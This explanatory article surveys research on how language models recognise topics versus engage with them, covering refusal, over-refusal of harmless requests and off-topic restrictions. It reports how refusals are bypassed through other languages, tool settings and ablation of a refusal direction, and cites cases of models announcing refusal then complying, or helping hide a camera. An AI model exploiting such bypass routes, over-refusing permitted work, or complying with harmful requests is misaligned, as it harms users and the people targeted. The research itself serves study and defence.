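# Separating a language model's comprehension of a topic from its engagement with it

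## What does it mean for a model to understand a topic without engaging with it?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing a plausible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose makers trained them further to write helpful replies. Such a model can often detect a subject in a message, classify it correctly and explain it, yet still write nothing about it. It may refuse, change the subject, or give an answer that follows a prescribed line. Here, comprehension means what a model can detect, classify, explain or use about a topic, whatever it then writes. Engagement means output that takes up the topic by answering, continuing, naming or elaborating on it.

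Quite different groups want models that understand a topic without engaging with it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) give the example of content moderation, where a model has to recognise abuse but should not write it. They also suggest that a model might learn from copyrighted text without reproducing it. Developers worried about dangerous knowledge want a model that notices when a chemistry question is heading towards a nerve agent, and stops there. Companies want customer-service bots that avoid certain subjects, and governments that censor political topics want chatbots that recognise a forbidden topic however it is worded.

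### How a language model reads and writes

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, which add information to it, some of it from earlier tokens. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of "bank", whose vector shifts towards the riverside meaning when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The model uses the last activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

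The model gets its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, it works through an enormous body of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal settings) to make the true next token more probable. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. In post-training, developers show the model sample conversations and reward the replies they prefer. Models learn to refuse during this second stage, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024).

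A chat template, which is a fixed format, turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens for the model. Markers show where the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) begin, where the user's turn begins, and where the assistant's turn should start. The model continues from the last marker. The same weights process the operator's instructions, the user's question and the reply, with no separate parts for reading and writing.

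Training mixes comprehension and engagement just as thoroughly. Suppose a pretraining document contains an insult and then the reply "That was uncalled for". The model is trained to make each word of the insult more probable, which teaches it to write insults. It is also trained to predict the reply, which is easier if it has registered the insult, and this teaches it to recognize insults. Ordinary training uses every token both as a target to predict and as context for later tokens. Wang and colleagues write that the standard objective "inherently entangles" generating with understanding, and they propose using risky tokens only as context.

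Beckmann and Queloz put the dependence more strongly. In their account, a model learns to tell two inputs apart only if the difference helps it predict what comes next. This still leaves some room for comprehension without engagement, because what comes next need not be more of the same topic. For example, recognizing an insult can help a model predict a refusal or the reply "That was uncalled for".

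An operator who forbids a topic usually has to name it, which puts the name in the model's context. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tested this with pairs of rivals such as Nike and Adidas, in conversations designed to draw out the unwanted name. When instructed to avoid the name, GPT-4 mentioned it 13% of the time, down from 33% without the instruction, while OpenHermes-7B, a small open model, went from 33% to 36%. These models are now old, but the test is still the simplest version of the problem.

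### A carmaker's chatbot and its rival

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, a test of whether chatbots keep to company rules, invented a carmaker called AutoVia Motors whose assistant must not discuss other manufacturers. Let the rival be Toyota, and let four messages arrive:

- A customer asks whether the Toyota Corolla is more reliable than AutoVia's Cosmos sedan.
- Another asks the same about "the compact from the Japanese firm behind the Prius".
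- A third pastes in a German sentence about the Corolla's fuel consumption and wants it in English.
- A fourth reports that a dealer told her "only a fool buys a Toyota", and asks where to complain.

The assistant should clearly decline the first message or talk about its own company's cars instead. It should treat the second the same way, but to do that it must work out which firm the customer means. It is not obvious how to apply the rule to the other two. A translator who writes "Corolla" is not expressing a view on Corollas. A bot that turns away the fourth customer because her message contains the word "Toyota" is over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request that resembles a forbidden one.

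Philosophers of language capture this with the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Using a word means doing something with it, as in "bananas have a peel", while mentioning it means talking about the word, as in "'bananas' has seven letters", or reporting someone else's use of it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), who give these examples in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could tell hateful or false statements from replies that quote them to rebut them. GPT-4, the best model they tried, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. These mistakes carried over into moderation, where GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the rebuttals it had misread in this way, compared with 5% of those it had read correctly.

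Anyone measuring engagement has to decide whether a mention counts. AutoVia's rule covers "any mention", so even a polite "I can't discuss Toyota" breaks it. In the opening illustration of Castricato and colleagues' paper, a chatbot properly declines to answer questions about American universities, but that reply would also fail under their grading instructions, which count any direct or indirect mention.

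### Scoring the replies

Engagement is easier to measure than comprehension because it is visible in the reply. A grader reads the reply and notes whether it answers, openly refuses, deflects, slants or names. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful requests by what each reply delivered rather than what it announced, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then comply. Choi and colleagues disguised forbidden requests and found that 61 to 65% of the rule-breaking replies from commercial models opened with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly answered without refusing first.

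*Compass* counts a reply to a forbidden question as a pass only if the reply both refuses and follows the policy, so an assistant that chatted about the Cosmos and never named Toyota would fail. The models passed on only 13 to 40% of plainly forbidden questions, but some of the failures may be replies that avoided the topic without refusing.

Engagement can also be partial. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built questions that touch several company rules at once. The right reply is often a partial answer, such as one that describes a food product but leaves out personal medical advice. Five recent models erred on 2 to 4% of questions under a single rule, but on 16 to 49% when one reply had to satisfy several rules.

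Comprehension takes more contriving. A tester can ask the model to classify the message (does this concern a rival carmaker?), to explain it, or to answer an adjacent question, such as who makes the Prius, in a fresh conversation without the rule. Or the tester can leave the output aside and examine the activations with a probe, which the next part explains. Crossing the two measurements gives four outcomes for the AutoVia assistant:

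| | The reply takes up Toyota | The reply stays off Toyota |
|---|---|---|
| **The model recognises Toyota** | It compares the two cars, perhaps after an apology | It declines, or praises the Cosmos |
| **The model does not recognise Toyota** | It remarks that the Japanese compact sounds economical, and links it to no rival | It praises the Cosmos, because the clue about the Prius led nowhere |

The trouble is in the right-hand column. Both cells can hold the same reply, word for word. An assistant that praises the Cosmos may have identified Toyota and steered round it, or may have had no idea which firm the customer meant, and no amount of staring at the reply will settle which. (There is a further possibility inside the top row: a model can recognise Toyota and fail to connect it with the ban.)

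An open refusal often doesn't show whether a model understands a topic. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish refusals due to inability ("cannot") from refusals due to rules ("should not"), and the two would be easy to tell apart if models always gave their true reason. But Li and colleagues found that 23% of refusals gave no reason, rising to 92% for GPT-4o. A stated reason may also be false. If post-training taught a model to reply "I have no information on that" whenever a banned topic came up, a grader would classify the reply as inability even if the model understood the topic.

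Asking adjacent questions avoids some of this difficulty. If a model names the maker of the Prius in a fresh conversation, it has the knowledge, so ignorance no longer explains its silence. If it fails to name the maker, the result is much harder to interpret, because the restriction may have spread to the test question. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on the website Oliver's Notes, lists four ways in which information can be present inside a model without ever appearing in its output. A later component may push the relevant token's probability back down. The information may never reach the part of the activation from which the model computes its output. The probability may be spread over so many phrasings that none looks likely. Or post-training may divert the reply altogether.

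### Looking inside

In an imaginary model, each activation has only two numbers, whereas activations in real models have thousands. Researchers run many messages about Toyota through the model and find an average activation of (3, 2). The average for messages on other subjects is (1, 1). The difference, (2, 1), is a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it makes an activation more like those for messages about Toyota.

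Suppose a new message has the activation (2.5, 2). Multiplying each number by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the results gives 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7. The same calculation gives 8 and 3 for the two averages, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 5.5, puts the new message in the Toyota group. This is the simplest form of a linear probe. In practice, researchers often fit the multipliers to labelled examples.

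Researchers can also use the same direction to intervene on the model. In activation steering, they add it to an activation while the model is running. For example, adding (2, 1) to the activation for a message about the weather moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the Toyota average, and the researchers check whether the reply changes. In ablation, they remove the direction. Subtracting 1.4 times (2, 1) from the new message's activation leaves (−0.3, 0.6), which scores zero on the probe. Researchers can also ablate whole components or weights.

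Suppose a later layer determines whether the model refuses by computing a refusal score, the first number minus twice the second. The score is 3 − 4 = −1 for the Toyota average and 1 − 2 = −1 for the other average. The probe separates the two groups easily, but the difference between them doesn't affect the score. Steering the weather message doesn't change its score of −1, and ablating the new message doesn't change its score of −1.5.

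Something like this happens in real models. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, paired scenarios about topics such as casinos, investments and reimbursements, in which an earlier outcome was either settled or still open. They computed a direction from 756 matched pairs by the same subtraction of averages, and it distinguished settled from open outcomes in new prompts. They then asked the model how much it would risk in casino and investment scenarios, and steering along the direction barely changed its choices. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average stake rose slightly whichever way they steered. They tested only one layer of one small model, and another direction might have changed the stakes, but the result shows that being able to read a distinction from a model's activations is not enough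 to conclude that the model uses it.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a review of the idea that models store concepts as directions, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn that the literature often conflates the claim that a model forms a readable representation with the claim that its later computation uses it. Only an intervention provides evidence about the second claim, and a good probe score can be misleading even about the first. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a powerful probe may learn the property from its own training examples instead of finding it in the model, which is one reason researchers prefer simple linear probes and run control tasks alongside them.

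A low probe score is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a model trained on the board game Othello that were only 62 to 75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model had the information all along, but encoded it by whose turn it was rather than by color. Other concepts do not lie along a line at all. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle.

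Ablation needs its own controls, since removing almost anything might damage a model enough to change its answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) included such controls in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, broke its activations into thousands of separate features, and identified which features a truth probe relied on and which the model's answer was sensitive to. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. The model kept giving a well-formed "True" or "False" throughout. In repeat runs on fresh samples, the gap shrank to 10.5% for shared features against 5.9% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features did have some effect. Still, most of the features the probe relied on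 had little to do with the model's answers.

### In what sense this is understanding

Beckmann and Queloz give a functional account of understanding that does not depend on consciousness. They borrow from Wittgenstein the idea that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and ask whether models contain structures that serve this function. This is their reply to the objection that a program which predicts tokens understands nothing and has only statistics about which words follow which.

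They distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways a thing can appear to one internal feature. Their example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different descriptions, languages and pictures. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. State-of-the-world understanding links such features into facts, and principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with the rule that generates them. An AutoVia assistant that connects "Toyota" with "the firm behind the Prius" has conceptual understanding, but it needs state-of-the-world understanding to recognise that the firm competes with AutoVia.

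Grokking is part of the evidence that models do more than count words. A model trained for a long time on a narrow task may first memorise its examples, then quite suddenly start to get new cases right, while its internal description of the data becomes simpler. A table of word counts would be unlikely to change in this way. But Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models understand as people do, and they point to mechanisms that run in parallel inside one model. An assistant could therefore recognise "Toyota" by its spelling and "the firm behind the Prius" through a richer mechanism, and a ban learned in training could attach to either.

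## Does a restriction follow the topic or only its wording?

A ban on the word "Toyota" would fail when a customer wrote "the Japanese firm behind the Prius" instead. It would also misfire when the word came up innocently, as it did for the customer complaining about her dealer. A ban on the topic would avoid both errors. Testers can find out which kind of ban a model follows by wording one request in many ways and counting the refusals, as long as they also check that the model understands each version.

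In *Jailbroken*, an early study of how users got round chatbots' safety training, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) explained why a restriction might apply only to some forms of a request. Pretraining exposes a model to text in many languages, formats and styles, but the later training to refuse covers far fewer. The model can therefore understand requests in many forms that its refusal training didn't cover. They called this mismatched generalisation, and argued that scale alone would not fix it, since a larger model can read more forms. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse.

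If mismatched generalisation occurs, a model should still understand a request in an unfamiliar form but refuse it less often. Counting refusals does not test whether the model understood the request.

### Other languages

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each in English and six other languages. Every request included the address of a web page that would help the user carry it out, and the model could call a tool to fetch the page or decline. They kept the page in English so that only the language of the request changed.

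On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of those in other languages, and the rate was higher outside English for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 21% in English to 77% in Igbo, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 40% to 100% in Lao.

To test whether models simply call tools more readily in unfamiliar languages, the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless requests for a summary. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo, while their rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. The control is imperfect because a rate of 95% has little room to rise, but the models were clearly worse at telling the two kinds of request apart in Igbo. Poor translation doesn't explain much of the effect either. When the researchers kept only the Igbo translations that passed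 their strictest check, the average increase across all ten models shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points.

In a separate comprehension test, the researchers took away the tool and asked each model to summarise the user's goal in English. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), correctly summarised 99.2% of the English requests. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they correctly summarised between 10.0% and 48.4%, while the larger models summarised between 60.1% and 94.7%.

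Only the larger models are therefore a fair test of the hypothesis, and the commercial ones among them behaved much as it predicts. In those four languages, they usually understood the request but fetched the page for 71% of harmful requests, compared with 39% in English. After they fetched it, 61% of their replies were harmful, compared with 47% in English.

The small models also fetched the page more often, but their replies became less harmful, falling from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in Igbo. They refused about as often as before, in roughly a quarter of replies, while the share of useless replies rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. A tester who saw only the harm figure could mistake this for greater caution in Igbo. The researchers also split the requests by whether the model had summarised them correctly, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Harm stayed about level on the requests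 that the models understood (67.9% in English, 71.0% in the other languages) and fell on the ones that they didn't (63.8% to 53.7%), so some of the apparent safety came from models not understanding the request.

A further experiment kept the request in English and changed the language of the answer. The models read a translated page, and the researchers told them to reply either in English or in the language of the page. For the four commercial models, harmful replies rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when they had to use the page's language, with most of the increase in Chinese and Hindi. About half of the replies that became harmful had been refusals in English. The models read the same English request both times, so it is hard to put this down to a failure to understand it. The restriction seems to depend partly on the language in which the model has to write. (With political topics the pattern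 can run the other way, with a model answering in English and refusing in Chinese, as a later section describes.)

In the same experiment, Nawal and colleagues had another model classify the harmless replies. Of 200 harmless replies from the small models in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% were real refusals and 51.5% either blamed the language or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, those shares were 17.9% and 79.2%. No person checked these labels, and vague answers are hard to classify because a model might be vague on purpose. If vague answers don't count as unusable, the 51.5% drops to 34.5% and the 79.2% to 62.5%. For the larger models, most of the harmless replies were real refusals in every language.

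### Rewording

Ordinary rewording within English has less effect. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on sensitive subjects, each with two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 either refused all three versions or answered all three for 87 to 89% of the requests. GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Each model seems to have responded to each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The paraphrases also weren't written to hide the subject, so we can infer little from the result about clues like "the firm behind the Prius".

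### Tools, speech and pictures

The setting of a request can also change while its wording stays the same. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and in settings where the models could use software tools. The percentages below are refusal rates for five of the models.

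| Model | Chat without tools | Tools available, told to reply in words | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

All eight models refused less when tools were available, even before they were told to use one. Describing the model as an agent without giving it any tools made little difference. A judge model identified refusals in chat, but the tests with tools looked for tool calls instead. This difference probably hides some of the drop, because a model that helped in words without calling a tool would be counted as refusing.

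The models probably still detected the harm, since the researchers could read it from the activations in both settings. Mismatched generalisation would explain the drop if the models learned to refuse mostly in chat. Competing objectives would also explain it, at least in the last column, where an explicit instruction to act conflicts with the refusal. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

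In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured whether models understood harmful requests as well as whether they refused them. They built 2,902 requests of the sort that someone wearing smart glasses might make, each with a short first-person video and a spoken question. They scored each reply as a refusal or not, counting safe advice that withheld the harmful help as a refusal. Separately, they asked the model what the user wanted to do, whether it could cause harm, and if so to whom and how. A judge model compared these answers with reference answers. The tested model counted as having understood if it got the action right and scored at least three out of five on the harm.

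Crossing the two scores gives the same four outcomes as the Toyota table. These are the percentages for four of the nine models:

| Model | Understood and refused | Refused without understanding | Understood and answered | Answered without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 64.5 |
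| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |

The last two models refused at similar rates, 26% and 23%. But VITA-1.5 hadn't understood more than four fifths of the requests it refused, compared with about two fifths for Qwen. Gemini 3 Flash has the opposite problem, answering half of the requests it understood. One user wanted to record somebody secretly. When the researchers asked, Gemini correctly identified the aim, the victim and the invasion of privacy, but its reply to the user suggested places to hide the camera.

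Across all nine models, understanding raised the chance of a refusal from 24.4% to 50.2%, but I would be careful with the "understood and answered" column.

The researchers asked directly whether the action could cause harm, and a model may identify a harm when asked about it even if it missed that harm when answering the request. They also didn't compare each spoken request with a typed version, so the study doesn't show that speech or video caused the failures. Changing the voice made no detectable difference. When the researchers replayed a sample of the requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in five voices, including children's, it gave unsafe replies between 68% and 72% of the time.

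### Judging recognition from the reply

Asking extra questions adds work, so many studies have a judge model read only the reply. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses a judge with three labels. The judge labels a reply "safe with refusal" if the model declines the request, "safe with warning" if the model identifies the risk and responds appropriately, and "unsafe" if the model misses the risk and answers. No label covers a reply in which the model identifies the risk and helps anyway, and a refusal gets the same label whether or not the model recognized the risk.

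Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, address both gaps by judging each reply in two independent calls. One checks whether the reply showed awareness of the specific hazard, and the other checks whether it withheld the help the user wanted. Suppose a user sends a photo of a frozen lake with a thin-ice sign and asks where the children should skate, so that only the photo reveals the danger. A reply that points out the sign and declines is a "genuine refusal". One that mentions the sign but still recommends the middle of the lake is "informed compliance". "I can't help with that" is a "blind refusal", and a reply that recommends a spot without mentioning the ice falls into the fourth category.

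This scheme can only detect recognition that the model expresses in its response. Li and colleagues collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of them were the same sentence, an apology followed by "I can't assist with that request." The judge would have to label all 144 blind, whatever GPT-4o had understood. Han and colleagues' separate questions avoid this problem, but they prompt the model to look for harm.

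### Refusing harmless requests

A restriction that follows wording should also catch harmless requests that share the wording, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The two standard tests for this are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that look toxic but aren't. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), the work on XSTest identified lexical overfitting, or too much reliance on particular words, as a main cause of false refusals.

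Words that don't sound dangerous can also trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, "Give me step-by-step instructions for stealing a car" contains the harmless phrase "Give me step-by-step instructions for". A model that has seen many such examples followed by refusals may come to associate that phrase with refusing.

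Context can have the same effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers, and found that invoking legal authority made them refuse more, although a stated professional purpose might be expected to make them refuse less. The legal vocabulary may resemble the wording of requests that the models learned to decline.

Recent models make far fewer of these mistakes. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, meaning current models refuse so little that the tests barely distinguish between them. The exception was Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts. It failed to answer 23.6% of them, but a separate classifier run by the provider blocked 17.4% before the model could finish a reply, and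 the model itself refused only 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusals therefore came from the classifier and don't show what the model understood.

The choice of grader also matters. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that a safety classifier can't detect over-refusal, because the text of a refusal is safe even when the request was harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. The study instead searches for phrases such as "I cannot", a method that works only for models that refuse in predictable words.

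The use and mention experiment shows that trigger words can cause errors even when a model only has to classify text. When Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-4 moderate their rebuttals, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of those answering hate speech and 10.2% of those answering misinformation. An older fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the misinformation rebuttals, so it was doing little more than detecting the topic.

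Certain words made mistakes more likely. Rebuttals that mentioned vaccines, mRNA or gene therapy were often flagged, while rebuttals with blunt words such as "fake" and "lies" tended not to be. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies defending Jewish people but about 1% of those defending women. Errors were also more common when the text contained quotation marks, which ought to signal that the writer is reporting someone else's words.

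The researchers then tried teaching the distinction in the prompt. They defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples, and told the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. Its detection rate also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hateful statements and from 92.0% to 89.6% for false ones. The weights didn't change, so GPT-4 must already have been able to draw the distinction in most of the cases it had wrongly flagged, but it didn't do so reliably until the prompt explained it.

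### Staying on topic

Most business chatbots are given one permitted subject, rather than a banned one, and are meant to leave everything else alone. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, built a training set for this, with 1,080 artificial conversations in nine fields such as banking, health and travel. Each conversation came with detailed instructions for the chatbot and five distractors, which are user messages, written by a language model, that try to pull the chatbot off its subject. The training reply to every distractor was a fixed apology saying that the chatbot could only answer questions related to the scenario.

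The researchers trained a 43-billion-parameter model on these conversations and tested it on banking, which they had left out of the training. The model declined to engage with 23% of the distractors before this training and 99% afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only the written instructions, declined to engage with 74%.

These distractors were rather easy. After a chatbot confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good novel is obviously off topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like a natural next step. Two experts wrote harder distractors for 20 of the banking conversations, and every model did worse on them. GPT-4 Turbo turned away only 53% of them, and Mixtral, an open model, fell from 47% to 5%. The trained model turned away 75% or 95%, depending on which language model had written its training conversations, but about a fifth of the 95% version's refusals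 were of legitimate banking questions.

The experts' distractors were closer in meaning to the preceding message than the artificial ones, so the models did best when the change of subject was abrupt. This suggests they relied partly on how different a message looked from the conversation, and less on the operator's rules. The scoring also favoured the trained model, because the researchers looked for phrases from the fixed apology it had been trained to give. A chatbot that tactfully steered the user back to banking in its own words could have been counted as a failure.

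Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used a separate classifier that reads the operator's instructions and the user's message before the chatbot does and decides whether the message is off-topic. They tested several methods on about 17,000 artificial pairs of instructions and messages. Measuring the similarity between numerical summaries of the two texts caught only 42% of the off-topic messages. GPT-4o, given only an instruction to refuse them, caught 97%, and a small classifier trained for the job caught 99%. GPT-4o's score is not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 53%, because many of the off-topic messages in this test had nothing to do with the chatbot's job, such as asking a healthcare assistant for a Python program. The experts' banking distractors are probably the better guide to difficult cases.

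Separate classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar rules too. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested them on policies that an operator might write, including bans on financial and tax advice. WildGuard, a classifier trained on a standard list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.83 on ordinary safety tests but 0.60 on one set of these policies. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 1.) A second set contained policies that contradict the usual rules, for example by permitting slurs in a game. Training a model to reason before giving its verdict raised the score on that set from 0.82 to 0.88, but made almost no difference on the set with the bans on financial and tax advice. Newer chatbots' low pass rates on company rules in Choi and colleagues' tests suggest that they still find this sort of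 restriction hard, although the strict scoring makes the size of the problem uncertain.

### Can a model predict its own refusals?

A model that had a clear rule about which topics to decline, and could consult it, should be able to predict what it will refuse. Gondil tested this with the 300 requests and their paraphrases. The model first read a request and predicted whether it would refuse, rating its confidence from one to five. It then received the same request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction, and a classifier labeled its response.

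Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. When Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence, which it did for 85% of the requests, it was right 98.3% of the time. GPT-5.2's confidence was a much poorer guide to its mistakes, 80% of which it made at the highest confidence.

Accuracy depends both on how well a model can tell refusals from answers and on how much it leans towards predicting one of them. Gondil separates the two with a measure from signal detection theory, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about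 −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2, while random guessing gives 0. The four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5. Llama's d′ of 3.29 was slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, but Llama lost accuracy because it predicted refusal far too often.

A model could earn most of these high scores without knowing anything about itself, just by recognising harm and knowing that chatbots decline harmful requests. Gondil graded the requests from one (clearly safe) to five (clearly harmful). Two thirds of them were in the first three grades. Models refused only 0.3% of the requests in grade three, but 57% of those in grade four. If they also answered virtually everything in grades one and two and refused virtually everything in grade five, somebody who predicted refusals for grades four and five and answers for the rest would be right about 93% of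 the time, as often as Sonnet 4.

Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the definition of a refusal. Gondil counted partial refusals, in which the model declines one thing and offers another, as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 points, and GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%.

The requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others are the most informative, because only the phrasing differs. Gondil found that almost no request had a refusal rate near one half, and takes this as a sign that models' decisions are rarely borderline. But each request had three versions, so its refusal rate could normally only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. Requests with mixed responses therefore split two to one, and always predicting the model's more common response would be right about 67% of the time. On these requests, GPT-5.2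 predicted its own responses correctly 66 to 69% of the time and Llama 56 to 67%, no better than this rule. The two Claude models were right 75 to 79% of the time, so they had at most a modest ability to predict which wordings they would refuse.

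## Does a model represent harm separately from its decision to refuse?

Llama 3, an open model from Meta, refused to answer the question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" It may have mistaken a question about finance for one about violence, or it may have understood the question and refused anyway because it had been trained to associate words like "strangle" with refusal. The reply would be the same either way, so researchers have looked in models' activations for two separate signals, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and one that makes the model decline.

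### One direction for refusal

Research on this question began with a finding about refusal alone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result was a direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about yoga.

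This left open what the direction represents. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups of prompts differ both in harm and in what the model is about to do. Subtracting their averages captures both differences. Adding the direction might therefore make a model represent yoga as dangerous, or make it refuse without changing how it represents yoga.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds that the directions differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities, which fits the distinction von Recum and colleagues drew between "should not" and "cannot". But steering along any of these directions has much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests,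 both harmful and harmless. "A single direction" therefore describes how refusal can be controlled better than it describes how models represent refusal.

### The end of the request and the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harm from refusal by comparing activations at two tokens in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The first is the last token of the user's request, and the second is the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. The model has read the whole request by both points, and only the template's markers lie between them. Refusal rates depended heavily on those markers, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes them.

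To find out what each token encodes, the researchers used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They took the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, and the average for harmless requests that it answered. A new request with activation h then gets the score

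s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for refused harmful requests and (0, 5) for answered harmless ones, and a new request's activation is (3, 4). Its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the first average and 0.80 with the second. The score is the difference, 0.16, which is positive, so the request belongs with the refused harmful group.

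The requests that the model got wrong help distinguish harm from refusal, because the model answered the harmful ones and refused the harmless ones. At the end of the request, the harmful ones scored, on average, with the harmful group, and the harmless ones, like the one about strangling options, scored with the harmless group. This held for all three models and across their layers. At the end of the template, requests instead scored according to whether the model refused them, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

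A shared style may partly explain the result for harmless requests, because the ones that the models refused came from XSTest and the harmless average included other XSTest questions. Style can't explain all of it, though, because the representations of those same refused questions moved to the refused group at the end of the template.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each token:

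harmfulness direction = harmful average − harmless average, at the end of the request

refusal direction = refused average − answered average, at the end of the template

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered requests averaged −0.14. Llama 2's activations contain 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The two directions are therefore weakly related.

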